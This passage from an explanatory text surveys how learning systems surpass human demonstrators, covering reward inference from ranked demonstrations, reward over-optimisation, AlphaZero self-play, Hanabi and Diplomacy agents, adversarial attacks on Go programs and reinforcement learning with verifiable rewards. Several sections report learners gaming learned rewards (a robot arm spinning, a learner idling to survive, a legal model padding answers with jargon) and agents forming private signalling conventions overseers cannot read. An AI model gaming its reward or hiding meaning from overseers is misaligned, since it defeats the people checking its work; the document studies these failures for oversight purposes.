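Ranking takes work, and attempts of similar quality are hard to rank. Later that year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which needs no human ranking. D-REX first trains a copy of the demonstrator by imitation. It then has the copy play with different shares of its actions replaced by random ones (2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent in the Atari tests). As long as the copy is better than random play, more noise should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks the attempts by noise level and applies T-REX to them.

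D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was again Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. The researchers still provided some human guidance by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. Without these recordings, the learner sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive.

Learning to survive also accounts for some of D-REX's gains. A comparison learner that earned one point for every moment it stayed in the game beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Qbert, though by less than D-REX did. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can stay in the game indefinitely without doing anything, it scored 0 and 1. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both, so it must have learned more than how to survive.

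Adding noise cannot separate a demonstrator's goal from a habit, though. A faithful copy of the van driver takes the riverside road every day, and the detour becomes rarer as random turns replace the driver's own. D-REX would therefore treat the detour as a sign of good driving, while a person who ranked the routes by length would not.

### How accurate must the inferred reward be?

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the average demonstration. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to no more than 1. The condition is

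J* − J_D > g + 2e / (1 − γ)

- J* is the total true reward that the best possible behaviour can expect, and J_D is the average total of the demonstrations. The left side is therefore the demonstrator's shortfall.
- γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.
- e is the largest error the learned reward makes in any single state, meaning any situation that can arise.
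- g measures how differently the learner and the best possible behaviour act. For each feature, take the discounted total that each of them accumulates. The largest difference between the two totals is g.

With a discount of 0.99, the weights on successive steps (1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on) add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. In the worst case, the learned reward at every step is e too low for the best behaviour and e too high for the learner's, a total error of 200e. An error of 0.01 per state therefore adds 2 units to the required shortfall, and an error of 0.1 adds 20. If the best behaviour earns 1 unit per step, its discounted total is 100. Even with g at zero, the demonstrations would then have to average less than 98 with the smaller error and less than 80 with the larger.

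A poor demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet, because there is more room for improvement. But e covers every state, including those no demonstrator reached, and poor demonstrations leave more states unreached. Nobody can measure e from the demonstrations alone. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner with a bad reward can still beat its demonstrators by luck, as in Qbert.

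Rankings narrow down the possible rewards quickly. Brown and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so ten comparisons leave about one in a thousand. That result assumes the comparisons are drawn from all possible attempts. Comparisons among a dozen poor attempts can leave many rewards that rank poor attempts the same way but rank good ones differently.

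### Features that merely accompany success

A reward model can score well on every comparison it was trained on and still have learned the wrong reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robot arms. Causal confusion means relying on a feature that accompanied success in the training data but did not cause it.

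In one task, a robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model could use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the real distance. The signed distance is +20 when the spoon is 20 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 when it is at the mouth and −20 when it is 20 centimetres behind. While the spoon is in front, the two measures are equal, and smaller is better. Behind the mouth, the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the learned reward was higher for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

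In another task, the arm had to reach a target. The team trained the reward model on 52,326 comparisons, all labelled from the true reward, and it predicted new comparisons with 96.6 per cent accuracy. But a robot trained on the learned reward reached the target 10 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. The first robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. Its training had worked, since the learned reward gave it a score of 45.0 and the successful robot 3.4.

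An overseer who checked this reward model on fresh comparisons would have approved it, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the training data and none contained fast spinning. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a great deal in this task. But that requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant, and there is no list of them for a language model's output.

Later work describes the same problem in other settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so learners confused running to the right with getting the coin. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning began to use more citations and legal jargon, and its answers grew by 86 words on average. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage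 points. After training, it failed 141 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and correctly answered only 4 that it had previously failed.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between how well reward models perform in tests and in training. Reward models that reason before giving a score do better on test comparisons than models that only give a score, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a learner trains against them.

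### When the score rises and the work gets worse

Training can also take a learner past the point where its reward is useful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first two are common, at 49 per cent each. Their true acceptability is 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model scores them 0.62 and 0.48. The third is rare, at 2 per cent, and its acceptability is only 0.4, but it has a feature that raises its learned score to 0.64.

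Stiennon and colleagues penalize the learner for straying from the original model, and the penalty weakens as β gets smaller. Under this penalty, the ideal learner multiplies the original model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), where r is the learned score, and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| | Before training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average learned score | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
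| Average true acceptability | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Mild training helps because it moves the learner from the second output to the first, but stronger training moves it on to the third. The learned score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

This is reward over-optimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it systematically. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the "true" ones. It trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

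They described the curves with simple formulas. Let d be the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the average of log(p/p₀) over the learner's outputs, where p₀ and p are an output's probabilities before and after training. If the system generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned score, the true gain is d·(a − b·d), where a and b are constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d·(a − b·log d), with different constants. The team chose the first formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

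Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better true scores. In this set-up, the penalty for straying had about the same effect as stopping early, and it did not let the learner reach a higher true score at any given distance.

Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the learned score were true quality plus an unrelated error, and both followed bell curves of the same width, half of every gain in the score would be real and true quality would keep rising. Since it fell, at least some of the errors must be of another kind, such as those caused by a feature that becomes misleading only outside the range of the training data.

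More comparisons help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance. By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. The rule also suggests letting K grow in step with log M, since a learner that moves further than its comparisons can support risks over-optimisation. These experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, so the exact rule may differ for human judgments.

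A flawed reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward does no harm if it is too high by the same amount everywhere, because it still ranks all outputs correctly. Quality can also decline from the start. In *Better Call Reward*, the training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on a set of 84 questions dropped from 50 to 33 per cent. An overseer who expected an early improvement in accuracy would not have seen one at those checkpoints.

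### Robots that learn what people can barely demonstrate

Some tasks are too hard for the demonstrators. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, asked people to steer a two-armed robot using a virtual-reality headset. The tasks were to move a plate holding eight small tomatoes, to pass a marker from one hand to the other and stand it upright, and to pour wine into a glass. The operators almost always failed, but they could say at once what had gone wrong, for example that the plate had tilted or that the gripper had knocked the marker over as it pulled away.

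A coding agent used a description of each task to write guardrails, short programs that limit or adjust the operator's commands. In the plate task, the guardrails kept the two grippers moving together. The agent then studied recordings of successes and failures and revised its code. Operators demonstrated the tasks with the guardrails on, and the robot learned by imitation from both their successes and failures.

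| Successes in ten trials | Tomato plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Operator with guardrails written by experts | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Operator with the agent's guardrails | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Trained robot with the agent's guardrails | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Same robot without guardrails | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With only ten trials per cell, differences of one or two successes mean little, but the gap between the unaided operators and the finished system is much too large to be chance. The robot infers no reward here, so it has no learned score to exploit. It outperforms the unaided operators because the guardrails supply coordination that people lack at the controls. Anyone can still check whether it succeeded by counting the tomatoes left on the plate.

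A learner can also take the reward from the task itself if the task defines one, as the rules of a game do. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a learner follows a mediocre expert while that helps, then relies on its own experience of the reward once it can do better. This avoids guessing the goal, but it doesn't work for tasks whose goal exists only in people's heads.

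### Checking the learner where it ends up

People can check the rankings that T-REX learns from, because two clumsy games of Breakout are easy to rank and a second rater can review the first one's work. But the best of those games scored 32 points, and later learners scored about 400. None of the ranked games showed a player breaking through the top rows of bricks, so no one had judged whether that was good.

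One response is to measure how uncertain the inferred reward is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, recommends this for language models, often by training several reward models and comparing them. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) had already taken the idea further with a successor to T-REX. Given the 66 ranked pairs, it produces 100,000 different rewards that fit them reasonably well, in about five minutes on a laptop. The overseer can then check a learner's average score across all these rewards and its score under the most pessimistic 5 per cent.

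In Beam Rider, a player that did nothing had a predicted average of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best real player tested, because it stayed in the game for almost 100,000 steps. Its pessimistic score, however, was −1,557, which exposed the exploit. Its true score was 0.

In Breakout, the same test ranked a bad player above a good one. A learner that actually scored 401 had a pessimistic score of −370, while a player that never released the ball had +1. Both behaved very differently from anything in the demonstrations, and the method showed only which was riskier, not which was better. The researchers then ranked one recording of the good learner above all the original demonstrations and one of the idle player below them. After that, the good learner's pessimistic score rose to 289 and the idle player's fell to −13.5.

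Two judgments about the finished learner's own behaviour did what the original 66 pairs could not. An overseer should therefore reserve some ranking effort for such judgments, and repeat them after further training. However, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

It also matters that both judgments were easy. Anyone can see that a Breakout player who never releases the ball is not playing. If the learner instead produces a legal argument or business plan that the raters cannot follow, they may rank it wrongly, and the next reward model will learn their mistake.

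## How does self-play pass human skill without human examples?

A learner that plays against itself needs no demonstrator, labeler or judge, as long as the rules of the game determine who won. Samuel's early checkers program learned largely this way, but it relied on board features that Samuel chose and never reached master level. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented two programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, that started with little more than the rules and became stronger than any human player.

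### One turn of the loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, first described AlphaGo Zero. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The network starts with random settings, so its first games are random too. Training then repeats four steps.

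1. The network proposes moves. Suppose it gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

2. Search improves on the proposal. Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times. Each time, it follows one line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, gets a value for that position from the network, and updates the average value of every move along the line. At each point on the way, it chooses the move with the highest

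   Q + c·P·√T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the network rates highly, and it shrinks each time the search tries them. Suppose c is 1 and A turns out to be worth −0.2, because the opponent has a strong reply, while B is worth +0.3 and C is worth 0. After 100 tries, the search will have tried A about 12 times, B 86 times and C twice. These shares, 0.12, 0.86 and 0.02, are its improved probabilities, and the program picks its move from them.

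3. The game's result scores the position. The program plays both sides to the end, and a few lines of code count the board. Every position gets z = +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

4. The network learns from the improved choices. Training adjusts it to lower

   (z − v)² − Σ π·log p

   where v is the network's value, p its probability for a move and π the search's share for that move. (A small extra penalty discourages large weights.) In the example, the second part is 1.47 at first and reaches its minimum of 0.46 when the network gives the same shares as the search. If the network had rated the position +0.4 and the player then lost, the first part would be 1.96.

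The next round of search starts from better move proposals and better value estimates, so it finds better moves again. Early in training, the value estimates are useless in most positions. But near the end of a game, the search reaches final positions, which the rules score exactly, and accurate estimates can then spread back to earlier positions.

The second part of the formula is the same penalty that imitation learning uses. The learner still copies a demonstrator, but the demonstrator is the learner itself after it has searched ahead from the position. Search makes it a much stronger player. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the finished AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

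### Why there is no human ceiling

This formula contains no human moves. The search supplies π and the rules supply z, so once the search finds a move better than any person has played, training can reward it as easily as a familiar one.

The opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, because both are the same program. This keeps the results informative. When two players are equally strong, finding out who won gives one bit of information per game, but when one of them wins 99 per cent of the time, it gives only 0.08 bits. A beginner who played only against champions would lose every game and learn little from the results. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as its own teacher, with each round of training producing slightly stronger play and therefore better games to learn from.

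AlphaGo Zero had a safeguard much like Samuel's. A new version of the network had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the current best version before replacing it in self-play. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. To keep the games varied, AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to the share of the search each move had received, and added some noise to the network's move proposals.

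People still supplied some knowledge. The programmers wrote the rules and the scoring into the program and designed the network to suit a grid-shaped board. They also built into AlphaGo Zero the fact that a Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected.

### From random play to champion

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it won a match against AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

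The researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players, to see what human examples would have added. This network learned faster at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-play version beat it within the first 24 hours of training. As in Samuel's comparison with checkers masters, agreement with experts was a poor measure of strength.

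The 40-day version also beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against leading professionals, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same kind of network, search and training, but began by learning from human games. It also used board features designed by people and fast simulated games to evaluate positions, so the match does not isolate the effect of starting from human examples. The result still shows that a program can reach this level without them.

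AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the final matches, played at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to pass the reference program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |
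| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result for AlphaZero | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games | won 91.2% | won 61% |

The other 839 chess games were draws, so AlphaZero took about 57 per cent of the points. The training times are short partly because many processors ran at once. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 specialised processors generated the games. Four hours on all of them is 20,000 processor-hours, or more than two years on one.

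### Where the guarantee holds

Go and chess suit self-play because they are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. In such games, sound self-play methods are guaranteed to converge on an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

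This also means that the learner doesn't have to know which opponent it will face. If two separate training runs each produce a strategy that guarantees at least an even result, the two strategies will break even against each other, because one could only do better if the other did worse than its guarantee. Any equilibrium strategy is therefore safe against any other, including one found by a human player.

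The guarantee assumes unlimited computing power and memory, and real programs only approximate an equilibrium. AlphaGo Zero's search also needs the exact rules of the game to work out what each move leads to. Self-play has worked in poker even though players can't see each other's cards, but a learner that negotiates with customers has no exact rules for predicting how a customer will respond.

In cooperative games, the guarantee fails even with perfect rules and unlimited computing power. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A learner that trains with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, and the pair scores a perfect 1. But another training run may settle on a different lever,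 so learners from two separate runs will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would do far better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play never selects it.

### Hints that only the partner can read

This happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they try to play cards in the right order for up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Players share a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, good partners use each one to convey more than its literal meaning.

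Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents by the same self-play method, varying only the size and layout of the network and the random starting point. An agent averaged 23.97 points with the partner it had trained with, but 2.52 with one of the others. In one of the worst pairs, the researchers traced the problem to a colour hint that one agent used to mean "discard the first card" and its partner took to mean "play the second". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already found that mixed pairs of learned agents scored barely above zero.

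Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player during training. "Blue" then can't acquire a secret meaning, because the partner may see it as red. This raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether their cards were playable raised the average further, to 22.07, with almost no loss in score when agents played with their usual partners.

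The researchers then asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The test was small and the players were not experts, but the difference is too large to put down to luck. The self-play agent was also a fairly favourable choice for the comparison, since it scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design.

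Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made a larger comparison by using AI agents in place of human partners. They trained the agents to imitate more than 100,000 two-player games between humans, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. Each method below played 1,000 games with these agents, and a third mistake in a game reduced its score to zero.

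| How the agent learned | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 10.16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Training with an imitator of 1,858 human games | 19.41 |
| Off-belief learning, no human games | 21.04 |
| The human-like agents themselves | 22.76 |

Off-belief learning did best among the methods without access to the full set of human games. At its first level, an agent learns to interpret past actions only by their literal content, as if the partner had chosen them at random. At each later level, the agent learns to interpret the previous level's play, so conventions develop from a common starting point instead of from chance events in training. The table shows the fourth level. Self-play can therefore produce agents that work with people, but designers have to explicitly prevent private conventions.

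An overseer still can't tell from a good score what the partners are communicating. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much a player seems to learn from hints beyond their literal content. For each card played, it calculates the probability that the play would fail given only the hints' literal meaning and the visible cards, then subtracts the actual failure rate of such plays. First-level off-belief agents had a predicted failure rate of 7.8 per cent and an actual rate of about 6.2 per cent. Fifth-level agents had a much higher predicted rate, 24.1 per cent, but failed only about 2.4 per cent of the time. The gap between predicted and actual rates was 26.2 percentage points for pairs of people and 16.4 for people playing with AI partners.

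A gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also creates a gap. But *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) found one human practice that none of the agents had learned to the same degree. Experienced players sometimes point to one card to tell the partner to play another. When people played a card right after a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61 points, compared with 14 for fifth-level agents. Those agents still scored higher, averaging 24.16 points per game compared with 18.52 for the human pairs.

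How much people like a partner depends on more than the score. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play with a learned agent and with one that followed hand-written rules. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, reports that the scores did not differ significantly, although the team had expected the learned agent to do better. All 29 participants preferred the rule-based partner. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) later found that an agent's scores with copies of itself or other agents only weakly to moderately predicted whether people liked playing with it.

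People also have trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents trained with human data scored higher with strangers than human experts did. Experts playing with other experts still scored clearly higher than the agents.

### Diplomacy with seven players

Diplomacy, a board game about controlling Europe, has a two-player version and a standard seven-player version. In the standard version, only one player can win outright, but players need temporary allies to make progress. Researchers usually study it without conversation, so players can cooperate only through their moves. For example, one player's army can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

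*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human games. In the two-player version, DORA scored 87 per cent against top players over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player version, where players of equal strength would score 14.3 per cent each, one DORA scored 11.0 per cent against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games. One SearchBot scored 1.1 per cent against six DORAs.

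DORA was therefore very strong, but mainly when the other players were copies of itself. It did poorly even against DORA agents from a separate training run. One agent playing with six from the other run scored 3.2 or 7.5 per cent, depending on which run it came from. The two runs had apparently produced different ways of cooperating.

The 2022 study then tested DORA in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. DORA's average score over 50 games was 13 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points either way, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. That score was about average, but far below what its two-player results might suggest.

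A new agent, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but was penalized for straying from a model of human play, much as Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer was penalized for straying from its imitator. Its two versions placed first and third, averaging 27 and 26 per cent. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But three expert players who reviewed the games, without knowing which agent was which, all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Human examples were useful here because they showed the learner what its partners would expect.

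### Language models that set their own problems

Language models have no built-in opponent or way to decide a winner, so researchers have to create both. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model writes programming tasks and then tries to solve them. In each task, it must predict what a program will output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Before accepting a task, the system runs the code to check that it works, is safe and gives the same result each time, then uses that result as the answer key.

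The score comes from running code, as it comes from the rules in Go. To keep the difficulty rising, the model also earns a reward for setting tasks that it solves only some of the time. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that succeed, or 0 if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns 0.

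*Absolute Zero* reports average gains on coding and mathematics tests of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 percentage points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. These gains are useful but much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's climb from random play to champion. The models had also already learned from huge amounts of human text, so "zero" means only that this last stage of training used no human-written tasks or answers.

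Such gains level off, probably for several reasons. The model can learn only from tasks it sometimes solves, so its starting ability limits what it can learn at first. Running a program also shows what it outputs, but not whether the task was useful practice. A program that rearranges digits fifty times is hard to follow by eye, but practice on it may not help with anything else. In Go, by contrast, anything that beats the current opponent is progress at the game itself.

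The loop is weaker still when nothing outside the model can check the answers. In R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one repeatedly. The most common answer is then treated as correct. As the questions became harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. Voting could not remove mistakes that the model made consistently.

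### A winning program can still be unreliable

An overseer can easily check whether a program won, even if they could never have found its moves, because the rules determine the result. In Hanabi and Diplomacy, the overseer also has to check who the other players were, because the result can depend on them. The same Hanabi agent can score 24 points with one partner and 2 with another.

Judging a particular move is harder. AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the shogi board, which goes against established theory. Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest shogi players, said that such moves seem to put the program in danger, yet it stays in control. An expert who rejected every such move would often reject the better one. A win doesn't show that a particular move was good either, because a program can win despite a bad move.

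The overseer can compare two moves by having the program play on from each one many times. If the program wins about half the time in a game without draws, detecting a difference of one percentage point with reasonable confidence takes roughly 20,000 games for each move. The result applies only to players who can follow up the move as well as the program does. A sacrifice that gives AlphaZero an advantage 30 moves later may just lose a piece for a club player. Some of the program's ideas can be explained, and researchers have taught a few of them to grandmasters.

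Match results are weakest as evidence that a program is reliable everywhere. If a program wins all 100 games of a match, its true rate of losing to that opponent is probably below 3 per cent. That estimate doesn't apply to an opponent that is looking for a weakness. In the two-player version of Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents solely to beat DORA. DORA was better than top human players, but the best of these agents beat it in 90.5 per cent of games, and in 85.8 per cent when DORA searched more widely for good moves.

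Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the same kind of weakness in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They trained opponents that won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. These opponents do not play Go well by ordinary standards, but they win by leading KataGo into serious blunders. The same approach worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

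These defeats don't contradict the mathematical guarantee, since none of the programs had reached an equilibrium. Self-play mostly corrects the mistakes that the learner's own copies can exploit. If the copies never steer a game towards a certain kind of position, the program may misjudge it for millions of games without losing a game because of it. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents won't reveal this either, because those opponents rarely reach such positions.

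Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on the kind of position that had caused trouble, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended program.

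## What changes when an automatic test decides what is right?

A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go. A program can also compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code and check its output. When engineers use such a test as the reward, the learner needs no one to demonstrate the task or judge its work, just as in self-play. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

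### One success in twenty tries

Say that a language model makes 20 attempts at a problem and only one passes the test. That attempt earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. A common training method then gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantage is 4.36 for the passing attempt and −0.23 for each of the others. Training makes the wording of the passing attempt more likely and that of the failed attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A success counts for more when it is rare. If ten attempts had passed, each passing attempt would have had an advantage of only 1.

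If all 20 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries on average has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in a batch of 20, but the chance falls to 2 per cent if it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries.

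The test scores the whole attempt and doesn't show which steps helped. A useless step tends to appear in both successful and failed attempts, so over many problems its rewards and penalties roughly cancel. But an attempt that reaches the right number by bad reasoning still gets the full reward.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Fixed rules set the rewards by matching answers, running code and checking that responses followed the required format.

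The model learned to reason well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. No reward had depended on whether a person could follow it. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and a final stage of training on human preferences. The automatic test judged correctness, but people still had to add training for the other qualities they wanted.

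### New ability, or an old one made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts is right.

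The trained models scored higher when k, the number of tries at each problem, was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. One trained model scored nearly 30 per cent higher than its base model at first, but still fell behind as k rose. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

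Training can make a model better when it gets one try at each problem and worse when it gets many. In an invented example, a base model faces 100 problems. It solves 40 of them half the time, another 40 only 3 per cent of the time, and the last 20 never. Training raises its success rate to 95 per cent on the first 40 and to 80 per cent on 20 of the second 40, but the model stops finding solutions to the other 20 in that group.

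| Problems solved out of 100 | 1 try | 8 tries | 32 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21 | 48 | 65 | 80 |
| Trained model | 54 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates a model's attempts on approaches it already had. They found that the base models were already fairly likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Six training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems the trained model could solve.

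Guessing explains only a little of the base models' success when they get many tries, though the samples behind this finding are small. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were five of six (leaving out one unclear case) and four of six.

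Cai and colleagues describe two replies to the 2025 study. Some researchers found that the training does improve reasoning if the measure covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. Others found that longer and more carefully controlled training lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

Cai and colleagues' own experiment, from June 2026, used five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary training against tests lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points on average, which fits what Yue and colleagues found. Cai and colleagues then tried a procedure with three rounds. In each round, they looked for problems that the model solved very rarely or never in 256 tries, gave it worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed training against the test. This raised the share by 9.8 points over the base model. A few worked solutions were enough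 to make some hard problems solvable, which gave training successes to reinforce. But the solutions came from a teacher, so the result doesn't show that a test alone can create new ability.

The dispute is partly about how many tries should count. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. If a model would find an answer only once in a trillion tries, calling that answer "already there" is true but of no practical use.

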